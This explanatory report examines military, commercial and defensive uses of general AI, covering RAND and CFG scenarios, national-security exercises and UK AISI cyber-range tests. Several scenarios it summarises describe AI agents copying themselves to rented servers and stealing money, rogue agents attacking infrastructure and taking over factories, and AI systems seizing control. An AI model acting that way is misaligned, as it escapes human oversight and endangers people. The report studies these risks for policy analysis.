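# After general AI: military, commercial and defensive use, and what each does to risk and the balance of power

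## What counts as a path after general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, from writing software to planning a supply route. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all of them. Broadly, the companies and governments that hold such systems can arm a state, sell the technology, or protect people and infrastructure against attack. A path is defined by who holds AGI, what they mainly use it for over a period, and the terms on which anyone else gets access. The choice of path affects how likely a catastrophe is and who ends up able to give orders to whom.

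### Whether AGI has arrived

People disagree on whether the period after AGI has already begun. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. Neither man gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), and researchers have no generally accepted test. Huang had made the same claim months earlier by a very modest standard, which an AI agent could meet by making a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026).

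The results are uneven. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which the player must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar environment without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the organiser's standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. The organiser, ARC Prize, cautions that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians verified its steps with several checking programs within a day. Elon Musk announced that superintelligence was here, and Yann LeCun,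 formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that no AI system can yet drive as a 17-year-old learns to in 20 hours of practice (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026).

So the disagreement is largely over whether to judge these systems by their best work or their worst. Todd judged them by their worst in *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra. He argued that AI is impressively general, but not AGI, if it beats everyone at some cognitive tasks and loses to almost everyone at others. Official terminology doesn't help, because the US federal government now uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, a label some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*).

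Whether a system is called general AI matters less for the study of paths than one might expect. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, published by the research institute RAND, call the threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable" and expect advanced AI to transform economies and armies whether or not anyone can say when it was crossed. Judging a system is also different from judging its holder. The AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model produced OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous open question in mathematics, and that Astra formalised and verified it. This is a reason not to credit Astra with the solution, but it hardly counts against OpenAI, which holds both models and can use them together. LeCun's objection does matter somewhat for what follows, because systems that are strong at mathematics and code but weak in the physical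 world will probably change computer intrusion before they change infantry.

### Purpose, holder and terms of access

Military use means using AGI to coerce, disable or destroy an opponent, or to design the means of doing so. Commercial use means selling or releasing AGI to firms and the public for economic purposes. Defensive use means using AGI to make attacks fail or do less harm, without adding to the user's power to attack. That last condition is hard to meet, and most of the difficulties below come from it.

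Three tests help to tell these uses apart. The purpose is what the user wants to bring about, and against whom. The holder is whoever can alter the running system, refuse its use to others, or switch it off. The terms of access settle who else may use it, for what, at what price, and whether the holder can later withdraw permission. Access ranges from classified networks to open weights, where the developer publishes the model's trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter it, and can never recall the release. Differential access falls between the two and means giving defenders a capability earlier, or in fuller form, than everyone else.

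| Test | Military use | Commercial use | Defensive use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Coerce, disable or destroy an opponent | Earn money or raise output | Make attacks fail or do less harm |
| Usual holder | A state, or a contractor under its orders | A company | Anyone with something to protect, such as a ministry, a hospital or a software maker |
| Usual terms | Secret, and closed to outsiders | Open to those who pay, or to everybody if the weights are open | Early access for defenders, who share what they find with others at risk |

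### Three hard cases

A vulnerability finder is a system that searches software for flaws an attacker could use to get in. Suppose a company sells the same finder to a bank and to an intelligence agency. The bank runs it on its own payment software and fixes the flaws it finds. The agency runs it on another country's telephone network and keeps the flaws secret so that its officers can get in later. Both customers do the same thing until the finder discovers a flaw. Technology that can serve both civilian and military ends is called dual-use. Shop-bought drones are a simpler example. *Beyond MAD?* (Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy, 2018) notes that terror groups have adapted them for guerrilla warfare.

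The bank's purpose is defence and the agency's is attack, but purpose alone doesn't settle how to classify their use. If the finder turns up a flaw in the commercial operating system the bank runs, the bank has the power to attack every other organisation running the same version until the maker issues a repair, even if it has no intention of doing so. Terms of access can remove that power, for instance by confining the finder to code the bank owns or by requiring the bank to report outside flaws to the maker at once. Many agencies like this one also protect their own government's networks, and they sometimes report flaws instead of hoarding them. That choice can have serious consequences. When the WannaCry ransomware spread through a flaw in Windows in 2017, Microsoft blamed a tool stolen from the US National Security Agency and criticised governments that stockpile such flaws. By these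 tests, the bank's use is defensive if the terms bind it, the agency's use is military when it hoards flaws, and the seller's business is commercial in both cases.

A missile shield can protect a state that strikes first from retaliation, even though it seems purely defensive. AGI might help to run a shield by telling warheads from decoys and assigning interceptors within seconds, or it might design better interceptors. Peace between nuclear rivals depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the standard example, because they can still retaliate after an enemy has destroyed every base on land.

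An example with invented numbers shows how a shield interferes with this. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads and the shield stops 80% of those fired. If the rival fires them all first, 40 land. If the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 90% of the rival's force, 20 warheads survive and only 4 land. In general, N(1 − d)(1 − s) warheads land, where N is the rival's arsenal, d is the share that a first strike destroys and s is the share that the shield stops. This shield could not protect its owner from a first strike, but a reckless leader might think it good enough to handle retaliation after striking first. Although four nuclear explosions would still be a calamity and nobody could rely on destroying 90% of the rival's force, the rival has to plan for a leader who would attack anyway.

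In the 1960s the Soviet Union built interceptors around Moscow. Partly in response, American planners fitted several warheads to each missile to overwhelm the interceptors, and the Soviet Union ended up facing more warheads than before. This is a security dilemma, in which one state's measures for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

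Whether a shield counts as defence therefore depends on its size, what other weapons its owner has, and whom it protects. A shield that can stop a handful of missiles from a small state still leaves a large rival able to retaliate, so it comes close to defensive use. A large shield adds to its owner's power to attack if the owner also has accurate missiles, so it belongs with military use even if its builders intend it only for defence. Sharing a shield might change its classification by making it less of a one-sided gain. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him.

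The third case is less dramatic and probably more common. A company sells a supermarket chain a logistics model that decides which lorries carry what, and when. It then sells the same model to an army, again for revenue. The army wants fuel and shells at the right depot, but when it buys the model it may not know whether they will be for an exercise, flood relief or an invasion.

When an army uses a company's model, whether the use counts as commercial or military depends mostly on who holds the model. If it runs on the company's servers, the company can prohibit certain uses in the contract and cut off service if the army violates the terms. This is commercial use with a military customer, and it gives the company some leverage over the army, at least until a government orders it to keep the service running. If the army receives its own copy on a closed network, the company has little influence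 after delivery, and the use becomes military as soon as officers plan a campaign with the model.

Purpose alone is a poor guide, even when everyone is honest about it. The seller and buyer of a system want different things from it, the buyer's aims can change after the sale, and a defensive system built in good faith still gives rivals a reason to fear it. Outsiders also cannot see intentions. They are somewhat more likely to find out who runs a system and under what contract, although military holders will often keep that secret too.

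### One path, several uses

One company can pursue all three uses at once. In the same week, it could sell office assistants to the public, give hospitals early access to a vulnerability finder and deliver a planning model to a defence ministry. Calling a path commercial means that commercial use predominates, and whether it does depends on what one measures. Suppose the company uses 95% of its computing power to serve paying customers but gives the army each new model a year before anyone else. The path is commercial if measured by share of computing power, but military if measured by lead, the time by which one developer or state is ahead of the next in AI capability.

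Volume seems the right measure for questions about jobs, prices and diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through an economy, an army or the world after its invention. Priority of access probably matters more for questions about force. For years, the path can be commercial by one measure and military by the other, so anyone who calls it commercial or military should say which measure they are using.

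The label is useful because it bears on the balance of power, the distribution of military, economic and political strength among actors such that none can dictate to the rest. In Europe after Napoleon's defeat in 1815, for example, Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia were each strong, and if one overreached, the others could combine against it. The opposite is a decisive strategic advantage, superiority great enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Companies and citizens matter here as well as states. A company that can switch off an army's logistics has gained power over its own government, and citizens can lose power to both companies and governments.

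All three tests assume that somebody controls the system. Loss of control can happen on any path. It means that AI systems act outside what any person authorised and in ways that people cannot readily correct, so whoever nominally holds a system would no longer control it.

### Sorting by actor, and sorting by grade

Earlier writers also classified possible futures, some of them in scenario reports that present the futures as branching stories. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy considered three kinds of actor that might build AGI: states, companies and rogue groups. They argued that a state with an "oracle", a system that answers questions but cannot act on the world, would probably use it to humanity's benefit if the state stood to gain from better cooperation among nations. A state seeking influence would gain a potentially incalculable advantage. They thought it likely that several states would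 seek one, and they expected catastrophe unless progress on global coordination kept the balance of power stable.

They worried about companies because the reward for being first tempts a developer to compromise on safety. They compared this with the disagreement between NASA's managers and engineers over the risks of flying the space shuttle, which came out after the Challenger explosion. Rogue builders would work with no oversight. They saw the WannaCry attack as an early example of the danger, because the attackers were apparently not well organised but still caused chaos on computers around the world.

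The "MAD" in their title stands for mutually assured destruction, in which each nuclear rival can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. They argued that MAD would not be enough to prevent catastrophe once states had AGI, even with people in full control, because a state could use AGI to wreck a rival's economy or plant code in its power grid. Though incomplete, the argument is plausible because a nuclear threat is an awkward answer to slow economic sabotage that nobody can trace with confidence.

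As a way of sorting, though, this is little more than the holder test. It does not separate a state that sells AGI from one that arms itself with it, and the paper's own oracle example shows that one class of holder can divide in two by purpose. The paper considers access only as a way individuals might acquire the means, since companies such as Google had begun to publish their machine-learning tools. It has no class for defence, so there is no place for a hospital that wants its records to survive an attack among states seeking advantage, developers in a race and rogues.

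*High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) divides AGI into two grades. "Low" AGI is a commercial product or service, open to a wide range of inputs, answerable to regulators and public opinion, and paced by quarterly earnings. "High" AGI is a state-grade instrument of power that its owners build for robustness and secrecy, keep under national command and deploy by mission. The names come from international relations, where high politics concerns national survival and low politics concerns trade and technical cooperation. Max prefers them to "dual use", a term export controllers coined, because it suggests a technology with a harmless main purpose and some harmful side uses. The criticism is fair on that point, since an army that orders a system for pre-emptive attack has no harmless main purpose in mind.

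In Max's account, state programmes take techniques from commercial laboratories by hiring their staff, reverse-engineering their products and spying on them, but the trust that commercial partners build does not carry over with the techniques. Max compares this to the European Union's reliance on Russian gas, which did not change Moscow's calculations about NATO expansion. Effects in the other direction require a political decision, such as a government restricting exports, investment or visas. Max therefore expects fragmented rules, with cooperation on technical standards continuing alongside a secretive contest over the strongest systems.

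The scheme works less well when one product has two kinds of customer. The logistics model counts as low AGI when a supermarket uses it and high AGI when an army does, even though the design is the same and Max expects the designs to diverge. Max does allow for hybrids, and holds that the categories depend partly on how officials frame a technology, so a government can try to move a commercial system into the security class by describing it as a threat. This is useful for predicting policy but much less so for estimating danger, because describing a system differently doesn't change what it can do.

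Max's scheme puts defence in the state-grade class, alongside intelligence work and the projection of power. A missile shield, a strike planner and a programme to repair flaws in government networks all belong to that class, while the bank's vulnerability finder counts as a commercial product. The scheme therefore separates government defenders from private ones and groups the government defenders with attackers.

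## How scenario studies divide the possible futures

Scenario studies add change over time to classifications by actor or by grade, which describe a single moment. A scenario is a short story about the future whose author states the assumptions so that readers can compare them with events. Most studies start from how many actors develop AGI and how fast it improves. Whether military, commercial or defensive use predominates then depends largely on who is ahead and by how much.

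### RAND's eight scenarios

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, RAND, 2025) places eight scenarios along two axes. One axis runs from decentralised development, with several or many actors close together, to centralised development, with a single actor in front. The other is who gains power: the United States, its adversaries, neither of them, or nobody because development stops. The researchers drafted scenarios from the literature and revised them after 26 interviews, mostly with AI specialists. They drew on assumption-based planning, a RAND method in which planners list a plan's assumptions and choose signposts that would show if one began to fail.

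The last column below sorts each story by its main use of AGI, which Pavel and colleagues don't do themselves.

| Scenario | Who develops AGI | Who gains | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Several countries | The United States and its allies | Commercial, with widespread defensive use |
| Cold War 2 | The United States and China, roughly level | China, which closes the gap | Military, with exports to win influence |
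| The Wild Frontier | Almost anyone | Companies and non-state groups, at the expense of states | No single main use |
| The Corked Bottle | A few states, under a treaty that slows them | Nobody | Cautious use, with secret military research |
| The New '90s | The United States | The United States | Commercial and military, under state control |
| Authoritarian Advantage | China in front | China | Surveillance at home and for sale abroad |
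| The AGI Coup | A few companies | The AI systems themselves | Commercial and military, until control fails |
| Mushroom Cloud Computing | The United States in front | Nobody, because conflict stops development | Force by China against the leader |

In Cold War 2, the United States keeps rough parity with China, but the scenario counts as a gain for American adversaries because power is relative and the United States has lost its clear edge. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI remains expensive, which shuts out smaller states and firms, and that neither side manages to cut the other off from the chips and research it needs. Both governments buy autonomous drones, submarines and tools for cyberattack. They also try to tie other countries to their own AGI products, so the rivalry is commercial as well as military.

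In the Wild Frontier scenario, by contrast, AGI turns out to be cheap, or thieves steal the trained models, or developers publish them. Export controls on chips also fail. A government then has to deal simultaneously with criminals, hostile states, and companies that are rapidly automating jobs. Some users also give their systems tasks too complicated for any person to check.

The New '90s takes its name from the decade after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal. American companies create AGI in close partnership with the government, more than a year before anyone else, and lead by several years in using it. The government takes direct control because AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, which makes wide access dangerous. In the coalition scenario, defence keeps pace with attack and the government lets AGI spread among friendly countries. Access to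 AGI in both scenarios therefore depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, meaning the cost and ease of attacking compared with defending, even though that balance is not one of RAND's two axes.

The Corked Bottle scenario describes a slowdown in AI development more than a halt. After an accident, perhaps one in which AI damages critical infrastructure, governments sign a treaty that restricts development and opens data centres to inspection. The United States and China both evade it and continue to fund development at a slower pace. The scenario requires the accident to happen early enough, and AGI to remain so costly or difficult to build that only a few developers need monitoring.

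The cost of building AGI thus explains much of what happens in three of these four scenarios. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that their axes are not fully independent, since cheaper training makes it harder for any one country to dominate. A bigger limitation is that they judge gains from the US point of view. They considered a further outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at the expense of everyone else, but included it in the first two. That outcome might be the main worry for most countries.

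Authoritarian Advantage also illustrates why inventing AGI may not be enough to win. In that scenario, China gains its advantage by putting AGI to work across its society and selling surveillance systems and infrastructure abroad, while unemployment and disinformation weaken the United States. Similarly, *AI National Security Scenarios*, a workshop report from the Canadian think tank CIGI, lists economic and military decline through slow adoption among the main risks to nations, alongside attacks by rogue actors.

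### Speed and belief

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, describes five scenarios. They differ in whether progress levels off or accelerates as AI research automates itself, and in whether one actor dominates. Each scenario has two endings.

In Plateau, developers run short of good training data and AI settles into useful, narrow products, many small enough to run on a phone. In Big AI, five American companies sell agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, to most of the rich world. Both futures are commercial, but one ending of Big AI is less clearly so, because European firms can no longer do without the companies and this gives the companies some power to coerce. They hint that they will leave the European Union if it does not soften its rules.

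In the Diplomacy scenario, an agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before its developer and the US military's Cyber Command shut it down. The scare leads to summits and joint safety research, and later to a bargain between Washington and Beijing. Each government stops its companies from releasing more capable models to the public but lets them continue development internally. The bargain restrains commercial use but barely affects military use. It is probably easier to agree on than a military limit, because each side can see the other's public releases but not its classified research programmes.

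In Arms race, each of the two governments pools its own companies' work in secret military projects. In Take-off, AI systems improve themselves until they run most organisations, and the scenario ends either in abundance or with the systems in charge.

The two variables narrow the possible outcomes but do not determine which one occurs. Both endings of Arms race start from the same moment in 2028, when China offers a joint pause in military AI and the United States refuses because it cannot verify compliance. A few decisions by two presidents then lead to different endings. In one, China invades Taiwan and a largely automated war follows. In the other, China blockades the island and threatens nuclear war, and the two sides accept a truce with outside auditors in their data centres.

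CFG also put dates in its stories, which makes them easier to test. In Plateau, progress has levelled off by late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 are some evidence against that date, although a plateau could still come later.

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori et al., 2025) instead divides the futures by what experts expect AGI to do. The dominance doctrine holds that the first developer of sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming superiority over its rivals. The extinction doctrine holds that people will lose control of superintelligence and, as a result, go extinct or permanently lose power. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work but leave civilisation recognisable. People who believe in dominance have a strong reason to favour military use, while commercial use matters most under the replacement doctrine.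 If the extinction doctrine is right, how the system is used matters much less than whether anyone builds it.

### What officials did in simulated crises

RAND has used its Day After AGI exercises to test how such beliefs affect decisions. For two hours, 10 to 16 people play the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and usually gets worse halfway through.

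*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Current and former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The third run had only one official, while everyone in the fourth was an official.

The players first learned that an unknown attacker had killed 26 people in Los Angeles through a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems. If China was responsible, the players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had carried out the attack and were taking over factories around the world. An effective response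 now required rapid cooperation with Beijing, which would be very hard to arrange after mobilising against China.

Some measures made sense whoever was to blame. The players wanted to harden critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate suspect data centres and prepare ways to disable dangerous robots. They also asked for backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to Beijing set up in advance. Most of these measures are defensive uses of AGI or don't need AGI. That is a modest argument for defensive preparation, since a military response depends on knowing whom to hit. The players also wanted weapons, and their ideas for attacking the rogue agents included electromagnetic pulses, which destroy electronics over a wide area. They disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to smash infected machines.

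A companion report, Predd, Chessen and Smith's *Infinite Potential* (2025), covers six runs of Two Moonshots, a scenario with a slower crisis. In it, American intelligence reports that the Chinese leadership has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

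Players often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw opportunities to give AI companies access to classified data. Players also wanted the government to be able to check the companies' technical claims for itself. Otherwise they split roughly between the dominance and extinction doctrines. Those who most feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or obstruct Chinese work, while those who most feared the technology were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues found that players who thought the first developer would gain a lasting advantage gave more serious consideration to options that could destabilise relations with China. All the players received the same intelligence, so their recommendations depended heavily on their assumptions about AGI.

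### One breakthrough in two worlds

An AI system that could design, write and repair large programs without a programmer's help would matter for military, commercial and defensive use, because banks, power stations and armies depend on software.

In a centralised world like The New '90s, one American company develops the system under government direction and runs it in guarded data centres. Intelligence agencies would probably get it first. American firms could rent it, and foreign customers would get only the access the US government allowed. China would have most to fear, because American agencies could search its networks for flaws faster than Chinese engineers could repair them. Its leaders could live with the gap, steal the system or attack. In CFG's Arms race scenario, China steals it with an insider's help and catches up in capability within months, but struggles to run the stolen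 models efficiently on Chinese chips. American citizens also have some reason to worry, because at first only about 200 trusted people know that the American project in that scenario exists, so voters have little chance to object.

In a decentralised world, several companies build comparable systems within a few months of each other and one publishes its weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run that system, and nobody can enforce terms of access. The immediate danger is to organisations that are slow to repair their software. In one ending of Plateau, a research group strips the safeguards from an open model, attackers use it against retailers and town governments, and small firms pay the makers of closed models for protection.

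A hoard of secret software flaws is much more valuable when only one organisation has general AI, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an agency's system finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software. With a monopoly, the agency can keep them all for its own intrusions. Now suppose k other organisations have similar systems, and each has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw within a year and reporting it to the maker. If they search independently, the chance that a flaw goes unreported is 0.7^k, so about 700 of the 1,000 remain secret with one other organisation and about 28 with ten. Copies of the same model would tend to miss the same flaws, so the real figure would be higher. The drawback of having many holders is that some will be criminals, who don't report what they find and can attack until users install a repair.

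Centralisation makes less difference to programmers. In Arms race, entry-level programming jobs disappear first, and in Take-off, where open models are plentiful, junior developers struggle to gain experience.

The speed of AI research may matter more than either. In the Big AI scenario, agents make the companies' research about 50% faster, but they cannot come up with promising scientific ideas, and the companies concentrate on products. In Take-off, agents triple the pace of research and begin to propose such ideas themselves. The leading American company then stops releasing its best model and uses it only internally. This use is hard to classify as military, commercial or defensive, because the company is using AGI mainly to build better AGI and extend its lead. It can decide later whether to sell the result, arm a government with it or use it to protect people.

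### What scenarios can and cannot show

Writing a scenario out in full helps find contradictions. Someone who plans for American dominance through export controls, for example, has to explain why allies would cooperate, because the United States does not control the chip supply chain alone. Scenarios also draw attention to cases that planners neglect. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling on the tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable".

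A set of scenarios also lets planners look for policies that work in most of them. The CIGI workshop concluded that governments should prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would have the United States stop trying to win the race or slow it down, and focus on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes.

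None of this shows how likely a scenario is. Pavel and colleagues deliberately chose futures for their impact, including some they consider improbable, so it would be wrong to give each of the eight scenarios a one-in-eight chance. Detail can also mislead, because it makes a scenario more convincing but less likely. Suppose The New '90s requires five conditions, including effective export controls and AI that stays under human control. If each has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.7^5, or about 17%.

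The exercises are similarly limited, because a few dozen people in two-hour sessions cannot show how a real president would act under pressure. They can reveal what officials would want to know, and Smith and colleagues use them mainly for that. Every player also advises the American side, so the exercises reveal little about how Beijing would respond.

Agreement between the studies is weaker evidence than it looks. RAND and CFG both treat centralisation as decisive, but they drew on some of the same people. Both reports thank Jeff Alstott of RAND, and CFG took advice from Daniel Kokotajlo, whose scenario *AI 2027* Pavel and colleagues cite. The field is also young. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described AGI's effect on competition between the United States and China as a comparatively neglected subject.

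A more serious objection is that scenarios are a form of hype and can help to bring about the race they describe. If officials keep reading that the first country to reach AGI may dominate the rest, they may hurry to be first, and their rivals will notice. Something similar happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians and analysts warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The warnings helped to win support for a large American build-up, although by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles. Pavel and colleagues give the objection some support in their commentary on RAND's own Mushroom Cloud Computing, where they warn that beliefs about AGI's strategic value could drive a conflict whatever the technology can really do.

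The authors would probably reply that governments were competing over AI before anyone wrote these reports, and that leaders who have never thought about a crisis will handle it worse. They could add that they don't claim to predict the future and that they describe treaties as well as wars. Frightening stories can also encourage restraint. Reagan wrote in his diary that a 1983 television film about nuclear war had left him greatly depressed, and four years later he and Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles, though the film was at most one influence among many.

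This reply works better for CFG than for RAND. In Plateau, American and Chinese officials come to believe that AI won't give either side a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race fades. Pavel and colleagues assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world, so they have no scenario in which it arrives and disappoints. They concede that a close follower might get most of the benefits, which would make coming first much less important, but none of their eight scenarios explores that possibility.

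## Military use: what general AI adds to armed force

Armies had specialised AI long before anyone claimed to have AGI. They use it to pick out vehicles in drone footage, guide missiles and sort intercepted radio signals. Each program does one job, and engineers have to retrain it when the job changes. A general system can take on unfamiliar tasks, link jobs that used to need separate programs, and do the work of scarce specialists in as many copies as the computers can run. How much this adds to armed force depends on how much physical work remains, such as building drones, which takes far longer than copying a program.

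General AI could produce a "wonder weapon", a capability that appears suddenly and gives its first holder a decisive advantage. Jim Mitre of RAND used the term in testimony to US senators, drawing on a paper he wrote with Joel Predd. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) gives the example of a "splendid first cyber strike", which disables the victim's networks so thoroughly that it cannot respond with a cyberattack of its own. He treats slower changes separately, as "systemic shifts". The advantage in these shifts goes to whoever adapts best. For example, general AI might favour those who search over those who hide, large numbers of weapons over precise ones, or central command over local command, or the reverse in each case.

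### Cyber operations

Ordinary attack software mostly looks for known flaws, and a skilled person has to work out how to combine them. General AI can increasingly do that person's work. Much of the public evidence for this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, often before release. AISI builds cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over.

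| Range | Reported in 2026 | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a weakly defended company | April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | May | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, a well-protected company | December | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
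| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones, a simulated cyberattack, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it and completed 22 steps on average across its attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. A month later the model had also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Its successes on The Last Ones rose from three in ten attempts to six in ten, but with so few attempts the rise could be chance.

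Zero Energy is much harder. It imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a separate workstation for administrators and software that guards each machine against intrusion. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. The range took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

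AISI told the models only to gain administrative control of the company's research systems. They formed hypotheses, tested them by experiment and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve runs is still a small sample. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed in all twelve runs about once in 20 tries (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05).

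The conditions of the test matter more than the sample size. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks. No security team was watching the network, one standard Windows protection was off, and the company used no cloud services. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error also let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended, though without login details.

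AISI nevertheless considers the results a minimum, because it suspects that the models can do more than it observed. Better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could all improve the results. They do seem to be a minimum for this network, but a military target may have staff who notice the intruder within an hour and cut it off. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) draws the more limited conclusion that it is possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

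Tests on real products also show large but uneven gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which a model must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any at the top difficulty level.

For an attacker, low cost may matter as much as skill. At $168 a run, $1 million pays for almost 6,000 attempts. If 1% worked against real networks, the attacker would take over about 60 networks. The number could be much lower, since defenders who catch one attempt can warn others. Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, also expects AI mainly to change the scale of attacks. According to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, he blames a coming rise in incidents on old weaknesses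 that organisations tolerated for too long, and says AI has not created new kinds of attack.

A splendid first strike must disable everything the victim could use to strike back, which takes far more than scale. Suppose the victim can retaliate from any of 50 separate networks, and the attacker has a 95% chance of disabling each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of disabling all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Even at 99% each, it is about 61%. A flaw common to all the networks would improve the odds considerably, but the attacker would also have to know that all 50 exist. Some have no connection to the internet, and the victim can repair others before the attack. Cyber operations are the most plausible source of a wonder weapon, but AISI's results do not come close to showing that one exists.

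The gain can arrive within weeks of a new model, since nothing has to be manufactured, but it may not stay exclusive for long. Haigh cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to six months, and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. AISI found a lag of six to ten months in its 2025 tests. A state that gets a new model first can still secure a lasting benefit if it uses the interval to steal information or gain access that its victims don't notice.

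### Intelligence and planning

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to recognise objects in drone footage. A general AI system could compare that footage with intercepted messages, shipping records and recent reports in any language. It could then draft several plans, estimate the fuel each would need and suggest how the enemy might respond.

Comparing sources helps because searches for rare targets produce many false alarms. Suppose an army is looking for 50 mobile air-defence launchers among 100,000 vehicles. Its image software recognises 99% of launchers but also flags 1% of ordinary lorries, which gives about 50 real launchers and 1,000 false alarms. If a general system checks each alarm against other evidence and removes 90% of the false ones, about a third of those left are real, up from about 5%, and the army has not had to buy another satellite.

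General AI cannot find a launcher in a tunnel by analysing sensor data if no sensor detected the launcher going in. The enemy will also adapt, using decoys designed to fool several sensors at once. Better analysis therefore helps most against an opponent who has not yet learnt what the searchers can do.

Organisational limits are just as serious. According to The Cipher Brief, an American national-security publication, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon provides its models only through the cloud, so the military cannot build them into weapons or the equipment that troops carry. An enemy will try to cut the connection early in a war. The US Army announced Project ARIA in March 2026, partly to develop AI that works when communications fail, but it is at an early stage. Aaron Estes, a former American defence and intelligence official, told the same publication that most military AI programmes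 stall between a prototype and a system commanders can trust. The programmes need clean data, clear authority and connections to old computer systems not designed for the purpose.

Headquarters with reliable networks should therefore benefit within months, and units at the front much later. Some of the benefit has already arrived. The American intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, reported that AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts.

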